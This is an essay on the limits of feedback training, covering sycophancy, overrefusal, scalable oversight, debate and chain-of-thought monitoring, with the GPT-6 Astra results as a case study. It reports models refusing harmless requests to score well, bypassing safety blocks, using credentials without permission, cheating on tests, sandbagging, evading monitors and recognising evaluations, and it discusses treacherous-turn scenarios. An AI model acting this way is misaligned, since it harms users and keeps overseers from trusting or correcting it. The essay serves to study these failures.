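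The agents also found that a model can easily look safe by refusing requests. In a separate experiment with HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, while methods that passed the check on harmless requests closed 28.6%. In the week-long run, the highest-scoring attempt earned 48.0 overall but failed the same check, and the best attempt that passed earned 21.6. Some of the early progress on refusals may therefore have been easy because developers weren't yet taking into account how often models refused harmless requests.

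One result favors the effort explanation. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. This training closed 65% of the gap across the ten kinds of harm with about 2,400 examples, while the released Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* estimates that the method was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than Anthropic's usual procedure. Reducing a failure can apparently take little effort once a developer can measure it. However, the scores are combined, so they don't show how much sycophancy improved. Nobody has tested whether the gains would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

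### Overcorrection and blind spots

A model that learns to resist users can learn to resist them even when they are right. One of the methods against dishonesty in Chen and colleagues' experiment was designed to prevent this. The agents asked the model to continue passages that came in two versions, identical except that one contained a true statement, such as that the capital of Australia is Canberra, and the other a false one, such as that it is Sydney. The model had to build on the true statement and correct the false one, so it couldn't succeed by contradicting everything. This method works only for facts that somebody can check, and a penalty for agreement has the same limitation.

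Overcorrection can also affect tone, as with the slight increase in discouraging "wet blanket" responses from Claude Sonnet 5. Training a model to be warmer might correct this, but it can cause other problems. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models to answer more warmly. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as answering medical and factual questions, although they did about as well as before on standard benchmarks. They were also more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad.

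Cheng's team found that people liked critical answers more when the style was friendly, but the team had fixed the verdict in advance. Training for warmth evidently changes the verdict as well. A developer who wants kind corrections probably has to reward the kindness and the correction together.

*GPT-5s are alive*, a commentary on the GPT-5 release, argues that if training penalizes only the flattery a grader notices, the model may learn to flatter in ways people don't notice. It says this would be more dangerous, though it accepts that making sycophancy less blatant is a large short-term improvement. OpenAI's results can't rule out this shift to subtler flattery, and the one-sided advice in Cheng's experiments shows how subtle agreement can be.

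There is some evidence that fixing one kind of sycophancy leaves others mostly unchanged. When the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment could use only plain imitation, they closed about 40% of the gap on slanted feedback but less than 2% on social sycophancy. A developer who measured only slanted feedback would have overestimated the progress. In the same study, agents that optimized for a single test of hidden instructions closed 71% of the gap on that test but also made the model worse on one of the two related tests.

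Broader targets do help. The best method against sycophancy also improved the model on a test the agents hadn't seen, in which a user persists with a false premise over several turns. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reports that another automated agent reduced sycophancy more than methods that don't adapt to the model's failures did.

Some of the most serious cases may need their own tests. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that emotional dependence and distress were particularly hard to measure, partly because they seemed rare. By October it had consulted more than 170 mental health experts and retrained ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 sensitive conversations* reports 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards in such conversations. This improvement came after GPT-5's sycophancy training, which suggests that the earlier training had left much of the problem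 unsolved.

### Missing knowledge and missing signals

The knowledge explanation fits factual errors much better. OpenAI's card gives results for seven models without web search on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions. For the questions each model didn't answer correctly, the last column shows how often it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong when not correct |
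|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 93% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 87% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 100% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 35% |

Accuracy barely changed when OpenAI replaced a model with a successor of the same class, but it was 55% for the full reasoning model and only 11% for the smallest. We'd expect this if size and pretraining determine which facts a model knows. Training with better raters might have removed some misconceptions, but it couldn't have taught the smallest model the thousands of details it was missing.

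Missing knowledge still doesn't explain why a model guesses instead of abstaining. The change from o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini suggests that training can change how often a model guesses, but the larger models changed much less. Their guesses may have been right often enough to earn more reward than abstaining, though OpenAI doesn't say how it rewarded abstention.

OpenAI had more success when it built the tasks itself and so knew what an honest answer would be. It gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were impossible to complete, for example because a web browser was broken or an image was missing, and rewarded it for admitting this. Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking deceived users 64% less often on impossible coding tasks, 82% less often when its browsing tools failed, and 90% less often when an image was missing. The improvement was smaller on AbstentionBench, a public collection of unanswerable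 questions, where it failed to abstain 47% of the time, compared with 56% for o3. That is a 16% reduction in failures, close to the 17% drop in accepting false premises between two Claude models in 2026.

Sycophancy about facts is easier to detect than ordinary factual errors, because a developer often doesn't need to know the truth. If a model answers a neutral question one way and changes its answer when the user states an opinion without new evidence, the opinion must have influenced it. Chen and colleagues describe a method in which an automated agent challenges the model's first answer without new evidence and trains the model to stand by it. No rater has to judge which answer is correct, though the model may also learn to defend wrong answers. By contrast, a model may give the same invented dissertation title however the user asks, so a developer has to look up the title to find the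 error.

The best explanation for sycophancy is that the feedback signal failed to penalize it and developers were slow to replace that signal. Some models already tended to agree with users after pretraining or instruction tuning, but a signal that directly penalizes sycophancy can reduce that too. Factual errors depend more on the model's knowledge, and rewarding guesses makes them worse. Better graders should help, and automated graders may already be better than people. OpenAI compared human reviewers with an automated fact-checker that could search the web, and the two agreed on 75% of claims. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the automated checker tended to identify more of the errors correctly.

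Both approaches are hard to apply to social sycophancy. No library record shows who was right in a quarrel, and a developer can't simply remove the user's opinion, because the user's story is the only account the model has. A developer could write the same quarrel from the other person's point of view and check whether the model sides with them. If it sides with the narrator both times, at least one of its verdicts is flattery, even if nobody can tell which.

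## What the gap implies for feedback training of more capable systems

Suppose a company has an AI system spend two weeks analyzing data from a drug trial, and the system reports that the drug is safe. A rater can't repeat the analysis to check the report. A developer who trains the system on raters' judgments of such reports may end up rewarding whatever makes a report convincing.

This worry leads to a pessimistic argument with three premises:

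1. Feedback training improves a behavior only to the extent that evaluators recognize it and reward it.
2. The behaviors that matter most in more capable systems, such as truthful reports on work nobody can fully check, resemble honesty more than refusal.
3. Evaluators' ability to check won't keep pace with the work.

Progress on refusals is therefore weak evidence that feedback training will keep more capable systems aligned, meaning that they act as their developers and users intend.

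The first two premises are enough for this conclusion. If refusals improved because evaluators could recognize them, their improvement is weak evidence about behaviors evaluators can't recognize. The third premise supports the stronger claim that feedback training will eventually fail at those behaviors.

Some of RLHF's developers share these doubts. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano writes that since 2015 he has expected simple versions of RLHF to run into difficulties and possibly prove unworkable, partly because it is hard to evaluate an action's consequences. He considers it very unclear whether these difficulties will become fatal before or after AI has transformed society. He worked on RLHF at OpenAI anyway because he saw it as a necessary first step. More ambitious methods, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a judge, also learn from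 expensive evaluations, so researchers first had to show that such learning was practical. Christiano thinks some of these methods could plausibly align systems slightly more capable than people.

### Learning more than evaluators reward

The first premise is too strong, because training on graded examples also changes behavior on tasks nobody graded. Wei's models learned to reject a professor's false sums even though their training data contained no arithmetic. More recent evidence comes from two tests that OpenAI built after it finished training GPT-6 Astra. In the first, another model blocked an action as unsafe, and the model under test could stop, look for a safer alternative or try to get around the block. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In the second, the models met warnings such as access-denied errors. Sol looked for a way past them in 64% of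 runs, and Astra did so in 19%.

These results show that Astra learned something general, but they don't show exactly what. A model that always reports truthfully and one that does so only when somebody could check would give the same answers on checkable tasks. The reward gap between them is therefore zero, so under the two-class rule, training on those tasks doesn't make one more likely relative to the other. Which one a developer gets depends on the starting model and how it generalizes. If evaluators also grade reports they can't check, the second model will earn more reward whenever a false report sounds better than a true one.

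Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, suspects that OpenAI's training was narrower than the scores suggest. The AI publication Transformer quotes his reaction to a test in which OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier but forbidden way to get the answer. Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Greenblatt was not encouraged that specific misbehaviors had dropped from high rates to about zero, which looked to him like "papering over specific problems" without changing the drives behind them.

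OpenAI replies in its system card that it did not build training tasks to target this test, although it penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions when they come up in other tasks. If so, Astra generalized from its training to an unfamiliar situation, which counts against Greenblatt's reading. But it generalized from one recognizable kind of cheating to another. A test would support optimism about honesty only if the model believed nobody could check its reports while the tester knew whether they were true. Even Christiano, a leading defender of RLHF, treats generalization from tasks with feedback to tasks without it as an open problem, and he lists research on it among the work he most wants to see.

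### High-stakes acts that are easy to recognize

If an AI system deletes a company's database or sends money without permission, an evaluator can see that something is wrong without understanding the rest of its work. A developer can write a rule against such acts and have a grader apply it, much as they can for requests for bomb recipes. OpenAI trains Astra to follow a written policy on when it must pause for the user's approval, for example before making purchases.

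Models have improved quickly on acts of this kind. OpenAI gave its models office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, each of which had a safe solution. When the models couldn't see the written policy, Sol produced an unwanted outcome 18.8% of the time and Astra 3.4%. Unauthorized transactions fell from 38.0% to 6.8%, and destructive actions from 2.9% to zero. The second premise therefore leaves out a class of serious failures that resemble harmful requests, and the progress on refusals is good evidence for this class.

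OpenAI's work on monitoring suggests roughly where this class ends. The company found that a monitor that sees only a model's actions could flag many highly destructive ones. But it would struggle to distinguish deliberate underperformance from an honest failure. For example, a system doing safety research could quietly leave out the most promising experiment. Its report may contain no false statement, and a reviewer would have to know the field well to notice the omission.

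Many cases fall in between because they depend on what the user has allowed. In one of OpenAI's simulations, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra found the service's secret access token and used it to read messages in the company's chat system. This may have been a sensible way to debug the problem, but the user hadn't clearly permitted it. A grader needs to know the user's wishes as well as the rule, much as with ambiguous requests about car theft or pyrotechnics.

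Feedback can only correct an act that happens during training, however obvious the act is. Testers can ask a model for a bomb recipe thousands of times and penalize every bad answer at no risk to anyone. They can't do this with what Christiano and others call a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is in a position to act against its overseers. Even if everyone recognized such an act, it would be too late to correct it.

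Rare failures pose a similar problem on a smaller scale. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks has a 61% chance of never appearing in a training set of 50,000 tasks. Developers can respond with adversarial training, constructing situations likely to provoke the failure. They already find many harmful answers this way, but the method works less well if a model can distinguish constructed situations from real ones.

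### Can evaluators keep up?

The third premise may not hold if evaluators have help, though it seems obvious if they work alone, since models are improving and people aren't. Checking work is often easier than producing it. Writing a program may take a day and finding a bug in it an hour, but confirming the bug may take only a minute if someone else points to the faulty line. Research on scalable oversight tries to exploit this difference by using AI systems to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone.

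Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI gave an early demonstration in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained models to summarize one aspect of a text and to point out flaws in such summaries. In one example, a summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom but left out that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. When someone had written a summary to mislead, the critiques also helped people find the intended flaw 50% more often.

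Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize, but their critiques generally improved enough to keep up. The team also trained the same models to say whether an answer had a flaw and to describe the flaw. It found no clear sign that the ability to describe flaws was catching up with the ability to detect them as models grew. Even large models may therefore detect problems that they don't explain to the person relying on them.

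Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tried the idea in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, using the kind of data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to explain each one. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered code. Because they had inserted the bugs themselves, they knew what a good critique should find. OpenAI used these ratings to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code.

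Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. But it invented more bugs than people did. People working with CriticGPT found about as many real bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer.

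The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and the critique may have swayed the reviewer. Still, the critiques evidently helped people find errors that the ordinary process had missed.

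McAleese and colleagues assumed that better error detection would produce a better assistant, but didn't test this by training one because of the cost. They used short pieces of code, and warned that critic models could introduce consistent biases of their own.

Newer studies test when such help works. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a coding problem or visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the first model also defended its solution to the judge without a critic. The judge's score, from 0 to 100, measured how well it identified both correct and incorrect solutions.

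The critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, and made almost no difference in the other two. Where it helped, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more correct ones. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic helps only when it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Neither condition held in the two pairings where the critic didn't help. They call this a hypothesis, since five pairings are few and the successful ones also used the most capable models. Further rounds of argument brought no benefit beyond that of the critic's first comment.

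The most recent experiment with people is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft, then read a short debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which might be the wrong one, and answered questions. Accuracy in that group showed no real change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

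The improvement is less impressive than it sounds because guessing would give 50%. Participants started below that because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to begin with a mistaken general belief. The reported percentages would fit a group of 92 people, in which case the margin of error is about 10 points and the final 57.6% may not be better than guessing. When the researchers combined several people's judgments by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. That is more encouraging, but a developer who trained on these verdicts would still reward the wrong answer about a third of the time.

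Debate helped AI judges less reliably. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. This matters because training requires far more judgments than people can supply.

Other researchers are trying to use such arrangements in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposed a solution, a second criticized it and the first replied before a judge decided. Compared with ordinary training on AI feedback, this reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring. Carro and colleagues call this the first evidence of its kind. They also cite an experiment in which training through debate raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*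 (2026) proposes reducing a complex disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify, so that less depends on the judge resisting persuasion.

Jan Leike, who worked on both of OpenAI's critique studies, is optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that the problem increasingly looks solvable, though he also writes that early models with heavy reinforcement learning, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lied or cheated on tests of their code. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes his reminder that the problem hasn't been solved yet and that people have to keep working on it.

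The evidence neither establishes nor refutes the third premise. AI assistance clearly helps people find errors in summaries and code, but researchers knew the answers in those tasks and could confirm that the help was real. For the drug-trial report, a developer would have to trust the critic partly because it had worked elsewhere, which again raises the question of generalization.

### Why the two failures have different prospects

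A bias toward agreement comes from rewarding the wrong thing, so a developer who notices it can change the reward, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. The bias needn't grow as questions get harder, because people like being told they're right about as much whether the subject is arithmetic or drug safety.

A detection failure gets worse as work becomes harder to check, unless evaluators improve too. The next table extends the earlier example, in which a model starts with 30% correct answers and raters who miss an error slightly prefer the wrong answer. Each row represents a harder task, on which evaluators catch half as many errors as in the row above. The last column adds a critic that always helps them catch 50% more. (The detection rates are invented, and training has β = 2.)

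| Errors caught without help | Correct after training, without help | Correct after training, with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64% | 84% |
| 20% | 41% | 52% |
| 10% | 31% | 36% |
| 5% | 26% | 29% |

The critic helps in every row, but one step up in difficulty lowers accuracy by more than the critic raises it. In the last row, training makes the model less accurate even with the critic's help. A fixed benefit only delays the decline, so to keep accuracy steady, the critic's help has to improve as fast as the work gets harder.

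Oversight may keep up with more capable systems because the models that do the work can also criticize it. On the summaries in Saunders and colleagues' study, critiques kept up as answers became harder to criticize. But Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that tested four forms of oversight, including debate, and found that all of them succeeded less often as the system under oversight grew stronger. These results are compatible because the critic and author were the same model in the first study, while in the second the system became more capable than its overseer. Whether oversight keeps up therefore depends on whether developers can trust critics that are about as capable as the system they criticize.

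This problem partly affects sycophancy too, because when nobody knows the answer to a question, a developer can't tell which claims to penalize a model for endorsing. But the developer can still test whether an opinion changes the model's answer. For example, they can ask for the drug analysis with and without a note that the company hopes for approval. A changed conclusion would reveal sycophancy even if nobody knows whether the drug is safe.

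### GPT-6 Astra and the value of a good score

Skeptics can accept that current models behave well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for his colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger calls most current language models pretty well aligned. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes alignment as improving with capability, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

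OpenAI's test results are an example of how both parts of that claim can be true. The company simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks and used a monitor to flag seriously unwanted actions. It flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times, so Astra's rate was 53% lower. But if OpenAI gave Astra more than about 2.1 times as much work as Sol, the total number of serious incidents would rise. More capable models are likely to get more work and more consequential work.

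Good scores are also harder to interpret for Astra than for earlier models. OpenAI monitors its models partly through their chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts or answers. This might answer the third premise, because an evaluator who can't repeat two weeks of analysis might still notice a decision to hide a bad result in the model's reasoning.

In OpenAI's tests, however, Astra's reasoning was a substantially worse guide to its behavior than that of previous models. The reasoning was often shorter and left out evidence monitors would need. Astra could also do more without writing any reasoning down, and had more control over what it wrote. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, and it could underperform on purpose without the monitors noticing. Monitors that also saw its actions were much better at catching sabotage. OpenAI stresses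 that most of these findings come from tests where it told Astra to evade monitors, so they concern what Astra can do more than what it tends to do.

The loss of monitorability also makes the encouraging results less certain, because the monitor that counted serious actions relied on the models' reasoning. If it were half as likely to notice Astra's serious actions as Sol's, it would have reported about the same drop even if Astra behaved no better. An effect that large seems unlikely, since many serious actions are visible without the reasoning, and monitors that saw only actions did slightly better with Astra than with Sol in OpenAI's tests. Undercounting is a more serious concern for subtle deception.

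Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence further. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being in an evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Astra falsified data in only 0.17% of runs in one of Apollo's tests, while Sol had done so in 36%. Apollo nevertheless concluded that it could infer little from low rates of misbehavior about whether Astra was aligned, partly because it had little time for testing.

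A calculation shows why. Suppose that a new model is equally likely to be trustworthy or to misbehave whenever it expects to get away with it. A trustworthy model passes a certain test 95% of the time. An untrustworthy one passes 10% of the time if it can't recognize the test. A pass then raises the probability that the model is trustworthy from 50% to

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.10} \approx 90\%.$$

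Now suppose that the untrustworthy model recognizes the test half the time, and in those cases behaves as well as a trustworthy one. Its overall chance of passing rises to 52.5%, and a pass raises the probability that a model is trustworthy to only 64%. (These numbers are invented.) The same test score is now much weaker evidence that the model is trustworthy.

When OpenAI excluded the simulated coding tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Awareness expressed in the reasoning therefore can't explain the improvement. Unexpressed awareness might, and it is harder to rule out for a model that writes down less of its reasoning.

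Tests can still reveal failures. In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't specify whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so the institute is unsure how it would act in a real one. The effect of the clearer instruction fits the history of refusals, since the model did best when a written rule covered the case.

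OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol overall, and regards the model's own alignment as the main protection against harm, with monitoring as an additional layer. This makes the first premise more important, because a developer who can't fully monitor a model has to rely on good behavior generalizing from training. OpenAI acknowledges the difficulty and is looking into alternatives, such as reading a model's internal activity or training it to confess. It says it will not accept further loss of monitorability beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that alignment generalizes. Transformer points out that this limit is unclear.
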